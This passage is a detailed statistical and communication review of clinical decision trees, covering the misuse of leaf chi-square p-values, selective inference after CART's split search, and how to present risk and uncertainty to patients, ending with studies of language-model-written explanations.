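A single tree should do best when risk changes in steps. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) tested this by simulation in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*. They took records from three groups of patients, fitted several kinds of model, and used each model's predicted risks to generate artificial outcomes. They then trained every kind of model on those outcomes and tested it on other records, so the tests for each method included outcomes that followed its own assumptions.

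| Patients | Outcomes from a regression: tree AUC | Outcomes from a regression: regression AUC | Outcomes from a CART tree: tree AUC | Outcomes from a CART tree: regression AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.748 | 0.745 |
| Traumatic brain injury | 0.710 | 0.806 | 0.702 | 0.712 |
| Minor head injury | 0.562 | 0.786 | 0.578 | 0.572 |

Even when a CART tree had generated the outcomes, CART was only 0.003 ahead of logistic regression for head and neck cancer and slightly behind it for brain injury. Most of the predictors in the head and neck cancer records were already categories, which suits a tree. When a regression had generated the outcomes, CART was behind by between 0.067 and 0.224.

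More data did not close the gap, and in the minor head injury records, where only 7.6% of patients had the outcome, CART's performance did not improve as the training set grew. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that CART loses information by cutting continuous measurements into categories and assumes complicated interactions between predictors that may not exist. A tree diagram cannot show whether risk in a particular disease follows steps or a smooth curve, so a developer who wants to use a tree should first compare it with a regression on the same patients.

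## What a chi-square test at a leaf measures

A risk of 35% calculated from 20 patients deserves less trust than the same risk calculated from 800. A developer can show the difference by printing the number of patients in each leaf, or an interval around the risk. Sivaprasad and Reiter use the chi-square p-values on their Busselton tree for a similar purpose, because they consider a rule followed by many records more certain than one followed by few.

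The paper treats a p-value of 0 as "100% confidence in the prediction" and a p-value of 1 as no confidence. It therefore rates the prediction for the low-risk leaf of 1,519 records (p = 0.0) as more certain than the prediction for the low-risk leaf of 19 records (p = 0.03). That ordering is sensible, but whether the p-values measure confidence depends on what the test compares.

### The missing comparison

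The expected counts in a chi-square test depend on an assumption, but Sivaprasad and Reiter specify neither the assumption nor the table of counts. They write that a p-value of 0 means the predicted labels match the observed ones, but this test cannot be calculated as described. Everyone in a leaf gets the same predicted label, so the expected number of people with the other outcome is zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

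Their scale also runs opposite to that of an ordinary goodness-of-fit test, whose null hypothesis is that the prediction is right. Suppose a leaf predicts a risk of 35%, and 34 of 100 new patients have the event. The chi-square sum is 0.04 and the p-value is 0.83. If 50 had the event, the sum would be 9.9 and the p-value 0.002. The close match gets the large p-value, which would mean little confidence on Sivaprasad and Reiter's scale.

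The scale makes more sense if the test starts from an assumption the developer hopes to reject, such as an even split between the two outcomes. This is the most natural reading, but it doesn't quite reproduce the printed p-value of 0.03. In a leaf of 19, five cases of heart disease would give 0.039, four would give 0.012, and no count gives a value that rounds to 0.03. If the test was close to this, at least a fifth of the people in that "low risk" leaf developed heart disease, about twice the share in the whole survey.

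### Three tests of one leaf

The choice of comparison matters a great deal, as the invented tree with 200 patients shows. Its leaf for patients over 60 has 28 events among 80 patients, and its leaf for younger patients has 12 among 120. At least three assumptions are reasonable for a test at either leaf:

| Assumption | Over 60 | 60 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| The leaf's risk is 50% | 7.2 (p = 0.007) | 76.8 (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁸) |
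| The leaf's risk is 20%, as in the whole group | 11.25 (p = 0.0008) | 7.5 (p = 0.006) |
| The two leaves have the same risk | 18.75 (p = 0.000015) | 18.75 (p = 0.000015) |

For the first test of the older group, the expected counts are 40 patients with the event and 40 without. Both observed counts differ from 40 by 12, so the sum is 144/40 + 144/40 = 7.2. For the second test, the expected counts are 16 and 64, and the sum is 144/16 + 144/64 = 11.25. The third test uses the four counts from both leaves, so both leaves have the same result. Its total of 18.75 is the sum of the two leaves' results from the second test.

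These p-values for the older group differ by a factor of nearly 500, although the patients and outcomes are identical. The ranking of the leaves also changes with the test. The younger group's prediction looks far more certain when tested against 50%, the older group's looks more certain when tested against 20%, and the comparison between leaves doesn't rank them. A reader who sees only "p = 0.007" cannot tell which test produced it.

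If the tree switches from "low risk" to "high risk" at 50%, the test against 50% is the most relevant to the label, because it checks whether the leaf is clearly on one side of the threshold. Testing the older group against the 27% threshold from the San Diego heart attack study gives a sum of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.12, so the data do not clearly support either label. A developer who wants a p-value to describe confidence in a label should therefore test against the threshold that produced it.

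The p-value describes the group of patients in a leaf, not any individual patient. In the older leaf, the test against 50% gives fairly strong evidence that fewer than half of similar patients would have the event, but the label "low risk" was still wrong for 35% of the patients in that leaf. A patient who took a p-value of 0.007 to mean 99.3% confidence in their own prediction would be badly misled.

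### Size and risk in the same number

For a leaf of N patients with risk p, the test against 50% reduces to

χ² = N(2p − 1)²

The chi-square statistic grows with the number of patients in the leaf and with how far their risk is from one half. A large leaf with mixed outcomes can therefore have the same p-value as a small leaf in which nearly everyone had the same outcome.

| Events in the leaf | Leaf risk | Chi-square sum | p-value |
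|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 20 | 35% | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 28 of 80 | 35% | 7.2 | 0.007 |
| 280 of 800 | 35% | 72 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 7.2 | 0.007 |
| 324 of 720 | 45% | 7.2 | 0.007 |
| 4,000 of 8,000 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

With 280 events among 800 patients, the p-value is practically zero, or "100% confidence" on Sivaprasad and Reiter's scale. The risk is still 35%, so the low-risk label is still wrong for about one patient in three. The extra patients make the 35% estimate more reliable, but they don't make any one patient's outcome easier to predict.

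The last row has the opposite problem. An exactly even leaf has a p-value of 1 however many patients it holds. With 8,000 patients, the risk estimate would be very precise, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 51%, but the printed p-value would still indicate no confidence. That is reasonable for the label, because neither label would be right more often than the other, but wrong for a percentage printed in the same leaf.

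Three of the leaves in the table have a p-value of 0.007, but their low-risk labels are right for 80%, 65% and 55% of patients. The p-value therefore cannot serve as the confidence score in a reliability diagram, one of Sivaprasad and Reiter's suggestions for future work. The diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence, and the confidence score should match the share of correct predictions.

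### Gini gain is a rescaled chi-square

The comparison between sibling leaves has a further problem, because it repeats a calculation that CART has already used to choose the split. Suppose a group has N patients and a risk of p, and a question divides it into a patients with risk p_A and b patients with risk p_B. If the question made no difference, the first new group would be expected to have ap events and a(1 − p) patients without one. Both observed counts differ from these by a(p_A − p), so the first group contributes

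a²(p_A − p)² / ap + a²(p_A − p)² / a(1 − p) = a(p_A − p)² / p(1 − p)

The second group contributes b(p_B − p)² / p(1 − p). Since p is the average of the two new risks, weighted by group size, p_A differs from p by b/N times the gap between the new risks, and p_B differs from p by a/N times that gap. Substituting these and adding the two contributions gives

χ² = (ab/N)(p_A − p_B)² / p(1 − p)

In the same symbols, the Gini gain for the split is

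gain = 2(ab/N²)(p_A − p_B)²

Dividing one by the other leaves

gain = (2p(1 − p)/N) × χ²

For the age question, p is 0.20 and N is 200, so the multiplier is 0.0016. Multiplying 18.75 by 0.0016 gives 0.03, the gain that CART calculated.

The multiplier depends only on the group that CART is about to split, so it is the same for every candidate question. The question with the largest gain is therefore the one with the largest chi-square sum. In *Decision trees for binary classification variables grow equally with the Gini impurity*, Grabmeier and Lambe (2007) proved that the two measures produce the same tree for a yes-or-no outcome if all other settings are identical. They also give an example with three outcome classes in which the trees differ.

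SAS's *The HPSPLIT Procedure*, the manual for a commercial tree-growing program, describes an option that scores a split by −log(p), where p is the p-value from a chi-square test of the outcome across the new groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, this score ranks two-way splits in the same order as Gini gain.

The two measures can rank splits in different parts of a tree differently, because the multiplier depends on the group's size and risk. In a group of 20 patients with a risk of 20%, a gain of 0.03 corresponds to a chi-square sum of 1.875 and a p-value of 0.17. A developer who keeps every split above a fixed gain will therefore keep some splits of small groups that have very little evidence behind them.

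### What the search does to a p-value

CART picks the split with the largest chi-square sum of all those it tries, so a small p-value for that split is unsurprising. Suppose a developer tests ten independent features, all unrelated to the outcome, and passes any with a p-value below 0.05. Each feature has a 95% chance of failing the test, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At least one will therefore pass about 40% of the time.

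CART usually tries many more than ten splits. Neighbouring cut-offs divide nearly the same patients, so thousands of candidate splits amount to far fewer independent tests, but the effect is still very large. Nakamura (2026) measured it in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* by growing trees on simulated patients who all had the same risk. Each dataset had ten features, and each group created by a split had to contain at least 20 patients. With 200 patients, CART could choose from 1,610 first splits.

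Nakamura then tested the chosen splits with Fisher's exact test, a close relative of the chi-square test for small counts, without allowing for the search. A sound test would report a difference at the 5% level in no more than 5% of cases. These are the actual percentages for some of the settings, each with 2,000 datasets:

| Patients and true risk | First split | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
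| 200 patients, 10% | 91% | 61% | 35% |
| 200 patients, 30%, related features | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| 400 patients, 10% | 96% | 81% | 63% |
| 400 patients, 50% | 99% | 91% | 80% |

The first split therefore almost always looked significant, even though the data contained no real pattern. Splits further down looked significant less often, probably because smaller groups offer fewer cut-offs and fewer events. If developers printed these p-values on their trees, nearly every tree would appear to have at least one well-supported split.

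Statisticians call this practice double dipping, because the analyst uses the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and quotes Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

The search for splits distorts results most when real differences are weak. In their simulations of trees for numerical outcomes, ordinary 90% intervals for the average in a leaf contained the true value only 36% of the time when the features had no effect, compared with 89% for a medium effect and 91% for a strong one. When one split is far better than the rest, CART would choose it in almost any sample, so the search hardly matters. This may be true of the first split in the ADHERE tree, which was based on more than 33,000 hospital stays, but it is much less likely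 for a Busselton leaf with 19 records.

The search also affects the other two tests, because leaf risks estimated from the training data tend to be too extreme. The estimated risk in a low-risk leaf therefore tends to be further below 50% than the true risk.

### Corrected tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With ten tests, a feature passes at the 5% level only if its original p-value is below 0.005, and the chance that at least one of ten useless features passes falls from 40% to about 5%.

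With 200 patients and 13 features, the tree could have chosen the age question from as many as 2,600 candidates. Correcting for that many candidates would raise the p-value from 0.000015 to 0.04, making the evidence for the split modest instead of overwhelming. This correction is too severe, because it treats "over 60" and "over 61" as unrelated questions, but the uncorrected p-value is much too low.

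When CHAID chooses a split, it adjusts each chi-square p-value for the number of ways it could have grouped the feature's categories. SAS offers a Bonferroni adjustment as an option for its chi-square splits.

Conditional inference trees, which Torsten Hothorn and colleagues introduced in 2006, reduce the number of tests by separating two decisions that CART makes together. In each group of patients, the method proceeds as follows:

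1. Test each feature for an association with the outcome, without choosing a cut-off.
2. Take the feature with the smallest p-value and correct that value for the number of features.
3. If the corrected value is above a limit such as 0.05, stop.
4. Otherwise, look for the best cut-off on that feature, split the group, and repeat.

With 13 features, the correction multiplies by 13 instead of 2,600. The method also removes CART's bias towards features with many possible cut-offs, each of which is another chance to find an accidental difference. According to Hothorn and Hornik's guide, the software can handle outcomes including categories, numbers and censored data, such as survival times for patients who were still alive when a study ended.

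The p-value on such a tree measures the evidence that a feature is associated with the outcome somewhere in the group. Neufeld and colleagues point out in *Tree-Values* that it does not directly test the difference between the two groups that the cut-off creates, and that it gives no interval for the risk in either. The p-value also relies on an approximation that improves as the number of patients grows.

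A tree can be hard to read even when all its splits are statistically significant. Mohammed and colleagues used conditional inference trees in their study of 10,050 emergency admissions, and kept a split only if its corrected p-value was 0.01 or less. The tree for normal or abnormal blood tests still had 29 nodes, including 15 leaves, and the tree for actual values had 37, including 19 leaves. Patients reached the lowest-risk leaf of the larger tree after six questions. With so many records, even small differences in risk can meet a strict significance threshold.

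A Bonferroni correction also protects the analyst only on average. In another simulation in the 2026 review, an analyst picked the largest of several measurements and calculated a corrected 90% interval for its true value. The intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the measurement picked did not have the largest true value. The simulation did not involve trees, but a corrected test on a tree could likewise be least reliable in datasets where the split arose by chance.

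### Testing on other patients

A developer can avoid this problem by testing the splits on held-out patients. Their outcomes played no part in choosing the splits, so an ordinary chi-square test is valid. Suppose 100 held-out patients reach the two leaves of the invented tree, with 14 events among 40 older patients and 6 among 60 younger ones. The risks are the same as before, the chi-square sum is 9.4, and the p-value is 0.002. This is weaker evidence than the earlier p-value of 0.000015 suggested, but it is not biased by the choice of splits.

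Held-out data also correct a bias in the gain. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) explains that the gain on the training data is always positive, whichever feature CART splits on and wherever it splits. Summing gains across a tree therefore exaggerates the importance of useless features. The paper proposes a corrected measure that averages zero when a feature is unrelated to the outcome.

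Holding out patients to check the leaves means growing the tree on fewer patients. In the *Tree-Values* simulations, which had 200 observations, trees grown on half of the data found fewer of the real splits than trees grown on all of it. If no held-out patients reach a leaf, there is no data to check its risk, and Neufeld and colleagues treat the interval as infinitely wide.

With held-out data, the developer can choose the tree in any way, including by trial and error or on a doctor's advice, as long as nobody looks at the held-out outcomes first. The other methods need a written rule for how the tree was chosen, because they require calculating which other datasets would have led to the same choice. Most clinical studies already set aside test data to measure accuracy, so counting the outcomes in each leaf would take little extra work. Sivaprasad and Reiter had 456 test records, but if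 these were spread across the leaves like the training records, only about five would have reached the leaf with 19 training records.

### Allowing for the search

Selective inference is statistical testing that corrects for choosing a hypothesis from the same data used to test it. It lets a developer use every patient both to grow the tree and to test it. The test calculates how often chance would produce a difference this large, counting only datasets in which CART would have made the same split.

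*Tree-Values* applies this idea to numerical outcomes. In one example with 100 observations, two sibling groups differed by 14.9 units. Neufeld and colleagues calculated that CART would have created the same pair of groups only for differences between −19.8 and −1.8 or between 0.9 and 34.9. CART would not have made this split if the difference had been close to zero, so nobody would have tested it. An ordinary test wrongly counts those small differences among the results chance could have produced, which makes the observed difference look more unusual than it is.

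They compared the methods on thousands of artificial datasets by counting how often a 95% interval contained the true difference between sibling groups:

| Level of the split | Ordinary interval | Held-out half | Selective interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| Second | 41% | 92% | 95% |
| Third | 55% | 92% | 95% |

The held-out intervals contained the true difference slightly too rarely because the comparison defined that difference using all the patients, including those used to grow the tree. They are correct for the held-out patients alone. The selective intervals had the right coverage at every level, but some were extremely wide, mainly in trees that would have changed with small changes in the data. Such wide intervals reflect the uncertainty accurately, but may give a patient almost no information.

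The 2026 review found that adding a little random noise to CART's choice of splits gives much narrower intervals for trees of the same quality. This might be hard to defend to a patient, because part of the explanation would depend on randomness added on purpose. Both this method and *Tree-Values* assume that the outcome follows a normal distribution with a known spread. That might be acceptable for calorie intake or blood pressure, but not for a binary outcome such as death.

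An earlier proposal did cover yes-or-no outcomes. In *Selective Sequential Model Selection*, Fithian, Taylor and colleagues (2015) describe a version of CART that, at each step, makes the best split available anywhere in the tree. They outline how to calculate a p-value for each new split, accounting for the search that found it, and suggest using these p-values to decide when to stop. They tested the general approach on regression, not on trees. In their example, which used records of 442 people with diabetes, the eighth variable to enter the regression had a p-value of 0.02 before correcting for the search and 0.32 after.

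These p-values can also be misread. Each one tests whether the model was complete before the latest feature was added. If another important feature is still missing, the p-value can be small even when the added feature is useless.

### An exact test for yes-or-no outcomes

Nakamura's paper, dated September 2026, gives a test for the kind of tree discussed here, grown by CART with Gini splits on a yes-or-no outcome. The test starts by assuming that every patient in the group had the same risk before the split. If so, the events were equally likely to happen to any of them. For the 200 invented patients, there are about 2 × 10⁴² ways to distribute the 40 events.

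Fisher's exact test compares the observed result with all these arrangements. Nakamura keeps only those in which CART would have made the same split after the same series of earlier splits. The p-value depends on how extreme the observed event count in one of the new groups is among the remaining arrangements.

There are too many arrangements to list, so a computer samples them. It swaps the outcomes of two patients, one with the event and one without, and keeps the swap only if CART would still make the same choices. After 100 attempted swaps, it uses the resulting arrangement as the starting point for 199 separate series of 100 attempted swaps each. It then ranks the observed result among the 199 simulated ones. This design guarantees a valid test even if the swaps never reach some arrangements.

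When all patients had the same risk, this test gave false positives in 0.3% to 2.8% of cases, below the intended 5%. Its rate is low because many simulated results tie with the observed one. A second version, which breaks ties at random, gave false positives in 4.2% to 5.8% of cases. The ordinary test gave them in 35% to 99%.

The more difficult question is whether a test this careful can still detect real differences. Nakamura placed one at the third level of a tree and counted how often the second version found it, given that CART had reached the right group of patients. With 400 patients in total, the results were:

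| True risks in the two groups | Unrelated features | Related features |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 71% | 51% |
| 15% and 45% | 32% | 24% |
| 20% and 40% | 10% | 8% |

With 200 patients, the test detected even the largest difference only 28% or 16% of the time. CART also often failed to reach the right group. With 400 patients and risks of 10% and 50%, CART reached the right group and the test then detected the difference in only 21% of datasets with unrelated features and 11% of those with related features. Using five times as much computing barely helped.

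The test would usually miss a doubling of risk from 20% to 40%, which would matter to most patients. This is partly because a third-level split in this experiment compared about 100 patients on average, not 400. A large corrected p-value deep in a small tree is therefore poor evidence that two leaves have the same risk.

The test does not cover pruning, missing measurements or settings tuned using the outcomes, and most published clinical trees involve at least one of these. It applies to one split at a time, so a tree with seven splits still has several chances of a false positive. A small p-value shows that patients in the group being split did not all have the same risk, but if risks also vary within the two new groups, the average risks of those groups might still be equal. Nakamura does not claim the method is ready for routine clinical use.

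All the tests in this group also assess splits, whereas Sivaprasad and Reiter attach their p-values to leaves. Evidence that two groups differ helps a developer decide whether to keep a question in the tree. A patient who has reached a leaf is more likely to want to know how close the printed risk is to the true risk, and an interval calculated from held-out patients estimates that more directly than a p-value does.

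### What the printed p-value still conveys

If two leaves have the same risk and each is tested against 50%, the smaller leaf has the larger p-value, unless the risk is exactly 50%. The uncorrected p-value can therefore serve as a rough warning about small leaves. In the Busselton tree, it correctly indicates that the prediction based on 19 records is less trustworthy than the one based on 1,519.

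It is an unreliable warning, however, because a small leaf can also get a p-value near zero. Ten patients with no events give a p-value of 0.002 against an even split, which rounds to 0.00, yet the interval for their risk reaches 28%. A leaf of 1,519 people would get 0.00 even if 704 of them, or 46%, had developed heart disease. Sivaprasad and Reiter also print record counts in the same leaves. Counts such as 19 and 1,519 show the difference in evidence more plainly, and readers can compare them without knowing what a chi-square test is.

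## How a leaf's confidence is put into words for patients

Sivaprasad and Reiter think the p-values on their tree would be hard to convey to patients and propose translating them into words, as Sivaprasad and colleagues had done in the earlier Busselton experiment. Both papers take most of their terms from a list by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, but they apply them to different quantities.

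### The 2023 scheme

In the 2023 experiment, a program turned each tree into text in five steps:

1. Keep only the rules that lead to a high-risk leaf.
2. Sort these rules by the confidence of their leaves, and add a word for each rule's "probability".
3. Move any condition that contradicts common beliefs about heart disease to the end, after "even if".
4. Join the conditions with "and".
5. Add a heading with the patient's age and gender.

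Sivaprasad and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the statistical significance of the leaf's prediction, and "probability" to mean the number of training patients in the leaf divided by the number in the group just above it. This probability therefore measures how common the last answer on the path was, not how many people became ill.

For Mr Bender, the group above the leaf is people with an unhealthy BMI who don't smoke heavily or have high cholesterol. His "probability" is the share of them who drink more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day. If 70% of them drank that much, his explanation would use a word for 70%, even if only 40% of those drinkers developed heart disease. He would almost certainly take that word as his chance of getting heart disease, because it would appear in a sentence about that risk.

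A leaf with a higher "probability" can have a lower risk. In the invented tree with 200 patients, the leaf for younger people has a "probability" of 60% (120 of 200) and a risk of 10%, while the leaf for people over 60 has a "probability" of 40% and a risk of 35%. The 2023 program described only high-risk rules, but the same reversal could occur between two of them.

### The 2024 scheme

Sivaprasad and Reiter drop this ratio and choose their words from the whole model's accuracy and a measure of the leaf. Their text describes confidence as a chi-square p-value, but the caption of the figure that lists the words refers to the Gini index, so another developer would have to guess which leaf measure to use. The choice matters because Gini impurity ignores the number of patients. Leaves with 7 events among 20 patients, 28 among 80 and 280 among 800 all have an impurity of 0.455, although their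 p-values against an even split range from 0.18 to nearly zero. With Gini impurity, all three leaves would get the same word, which contradicts the researchers' argument that a rule followed by more patients is more certain.

The word "possibly" also changed meaning between 2023, when it marked a rule with a high "probability" but low confidence, and 2024, when it marked a model with an accuracy below 0.9. By the later definition, every rule from the four trees in the 2023 experiment would need the word, since those trees were 77% to 85% accurate, but no rule from the 2024 tree would, since its accuracy was 0.92. A patient who reads "possibly" cannot tell whether it is a warning about one leaf or the whole tree, and may not take it as a warning at all. According to *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013), people typically take "possible" to mean a chance of about 40–50%.

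Nobody has tested either scheme with readers, as both papers acknowledge. Research on other health messages gives some idea of what such a test might find.

### How people interpret probability words

*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review of studies comparing ways to give a health probability to patients or the public. It covers 466 findings from 161 articles published up to 2020. Some of its strongest evidence is about words. The European Commission has matched terms for how often side effects occur to numerical ranges, so "common", for example, means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. In twelve findings that the reviewers rated highly credible, people thought a side effect was more likely, or worried about it more, when they saw the official word than when they saw the matching number.

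Patients can estimate a risk as much higher when it is described in words rather than numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of medicine leaflets, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the numerical equivalent. For "rare", the average estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

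Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people respond differently to words and numbers, but for terms outside the European scheme, whether the wording raises or lowers the estimate depends on the term. Readers also disagree about what the terms mean. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. Answers ranged most widely for "realistic possibility", which officially means 40–50% in the UK. The quiz takers were volunteers, not a representative sample, but a developer has no reason to expect patients to agree more closely.

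Readers come closer to the intended meaning of a probability when they are given a number, alone or with words, than when they are given words alone. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found this in a test of 1,202 people. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends giving the numerical range with any verbal probability term. Many materials for patients still don't do this consistently. All 198 decision aids examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* used verbal terms, and 49 used only verbal terms in at least one section.

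The class label at a leaf could influence how patients see the probability beside it. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which adding "normal" or "positive" to a test result made people react more strongly to the same probability. This is only one study, so the evidence is weak, but printing "high risk" beside 35% might have a similar effect.

### Percentages, frequencies and pictures

Experts agree less about whether to give the risk as a percentage or a frequency. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, argues that "X out of 100 people like you" is consistently easier to understand than a percentage, but the systematic reviews do not support so general a claim. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems equally large in either format. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker,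 Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews contradictory evidence on finding or remembering the number. Some studies favour percentages, others favour frequencies, and one found no difference.

Part of the disagreement is about the term "natural frequencies". Ancker and colleagues reserve it for counts that help people combine several probabilities, such as when working out what a positive test means. Even for that purpose, the 2025 trial *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* found that natural frequencies worked well for one test but odds worked better for a series of tests. A leaf's risk is a single probability, so these benefits may not carry over. The better argument for using a frequency at a leaf is that, unlike a bare percentage, it identifies the group the number came from.

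In 16 of 22 findings, people thought a chance was larger or more worrying when they saw it as "1 in X" than in another format. A developer who rounds 35% to "about 1 in 3" may therefore make the risk seem more alarming. In a large study, people remembered a percentage less well with each extra decimal place, up to three.

There is also good evidence for using pictures. An icon array is a grid of, say, 100 small figures, with those who have the event in a different colour. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compared 1,119 findings with the recommendations of an international panel on decision aids. They found strong evidence for graphics that show both the affected people and the whole group, and for avoiding probability words and "1 in X". People also remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks.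 However, *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a clinical study in which adding an array made patients worse at recalling the exact number soon afterwards.

Some heart disease calculators give a "heart age" instead of a percentage. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* describes a trial in which 32% of people given a heart age could recall it after two weeks, compared with 16% of those given a percentage. However, people found the heart age less credible, and it did not change their intentions to improve their diet, exercise more or smoke less.

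### Telling patients that a number is uncertain

There is less agreement on how to convey uncertainty. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 12 findings that compared a single number with a range or a similar display. In five, the range made the chance seem larger or more worrying, and in the rest it made no difference. In three findings, general disclaimers such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person" did not change how people saw the risk.

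*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding more directly by randomly assigning 730 people in the United States and 497 in Norway to one of six summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summaries described the uncertainty of the evidence in plain language, in standard phrases from the GRADE research grading system, or not at all. Half also gave a margin of error.

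Among people who saw no margin of error, the share who correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was rose with plain language from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway. The results for the GRADE phrases were inconclusive overall. Developers should therefore be cautious about borrowing an official vocabulary, even one that researchers have carefully defined.

The margin of error helped only a minority. Participants chose which of four statements best matched the information. Between 21% and 36% of those who saw the margin chose correctly, compared with at most 4% of those who did not. The margin clearly changed some answers, but random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Holst and colleagues also excluded people who failed attention checks, so ordinary readers might do worse.

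### One leaf written three ways

In the invented tree, the leaf for people over 60 has 28 events among 80 patients. The tree labels this leaf "low risk" and is 80% accurate, so the 2024 scheme would add "possibly".

| Format | Text for the patient | Risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | "Low risk (p = 0.007)" | Probably below 50% | Mixed up with the risk in one number |
| Verbal label | "Possibly low risk" | Depends on the reader | A warning about the whole tree, if the reader knows the code |
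| Frequency with a range | "Of 100 people like you, about 35 had the event. The true number could be anywhere from 25 to 46." | 35 in 100 | 25 to 46 in 100 |

Only the third version includes the risk. A patient could misread the first as a 0.7% chance of illness, and the second might be falsely reassuring.

Holst and colleagues' results suggest that many readers would not understand the range in the third version, so the text should also say plainly, "We are not sure of this number, because it comes from only 80 people." The range should be calculated from held-out patients. The text also needs a time period, such as "within ten years". Only 68 of the 198 decision aids mentioned one.

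### The fertility calculator and the question patients asked

Feedback on one risk calculator suggests that a clear number is not enough for some patients. The Outcome Prediction in Subfertility Tool (OPIS) is a public website that estimates the chance of a live birth across up to six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). It uses a regression model, not a tree, built on the records of 113,873 women in the UK. Sivaprasad and Reiter looked at feedback from 44 users, 37 of them patients. Every health professional found the presentation of the results user-friendly, but 13% of patients did not, and 24% of patients said they did not understand what their results meant.

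The OPIS calculator already gave the chance of having a baby in two of the formats that researchers recommend. In one example, the screen showed a 35.04% chance after one cycle, with the explanation that about 35 of 100 couples would have a baby. It also included a graph of the cumulative chance over six cycles. Patients' most common question was whether the prediction still applied to them, given some characteristic that was not one of the calculator's inputs.

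*Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) analysed 62 responses from 2020 to 2024, some of which may come from the same people. Of the 48 patients, 22% had difficulty understanding the results, while all 14 professionals understood them. The word "cycle" confused some users, although the site defines it.

One patient with severe endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb lining grows elsewhere, assumed that their real chance of a live birth was lower than the calculator's figure. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live birth, and the website didn't mention this. Another patient, who was in a lesbian relationship, pointed out that the question about time spent trying to conceive did not fit couples who go straight to IVF.

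The researchers also surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF and interviewed four of them. On average, participants rated their own understanding at 0.86 out of 1 but scored 0.76 on questions about the graph. Those who felt they understood more tended to score lower and trust the tool more. Eleven people are too few to establish these patterns, and eight of them had a master's degree or doctorate, but the gap between ratings and scores is in the same direction as in the Busselton experiment.

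No survey participant asked unprompted how the model reached its result, although six chose that question from a list. This is a problem for trees, because the path shows how the model reached its result but doesn't address the patients' most common question. Sivaprasad and colleagues suggest distinguishing characteristics that made no difference to the model, those that earlier research had ruled out, those with too little data, and those the model has no information about.

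A developer could add such notes to the Busselton tree, for example on BMI and family history, and explain that a characteristic missing from the tree may still be harmful.

### Explanations written by language models

Sivaprasad and colleagues propose answering such questions through a dialogue. They consider general-purpose language models unsuitable because they can invent facts, and suggest restricting a model to checked sources. Recent experiments show that machine-written explanations are appealing but need checking, though none of the experiments described below asked patients to read a language model's account of their own path through a clinical tree.

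In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained AI predictions, with and without text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and ratings of trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, with the largest gains among people who had the least experience with such charts. The study did not test whether people actually understood the charts better, and higher trust could do harm if the text contained an error.

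In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) looked for such errors. They gave five language models, some of them small or older, the SHAP values behind unfavourable decisions by random forests about loans, jobs and education. Certain feature values sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so the explanations were less accurate for those groups. Using a more faithful model removed this difference.

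The models also explained less to some groups, or described them more negatively, when the prompt included a person's sex, age or other protected characteristic. Leaving the characteristic out mostly solved this, but age can't be left out when a heart disease tree splits on it. Van den Bulck and colleagues note that a medical explanation may need to mention age or sex.

Fluent health text can also get its numbers and causes wrong. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* (2026) describes a sleep report that overstated how far a user's sleep fell below their average, giving 1 hour 38 minutes instead of 1 hour 9 minutes. Another report named causes such as late caffeine without evidence from the user's records.

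A program can catch many of these errors in a description of a tree, because the correct path and numbers are known. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) had language models imitate trees, including one with seven levels, and explain the results, then scored the output with a program instead of another model. For explanations based on SHAP values, *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a second language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and reports any mistakes so that the model that wrote the text can correct them.

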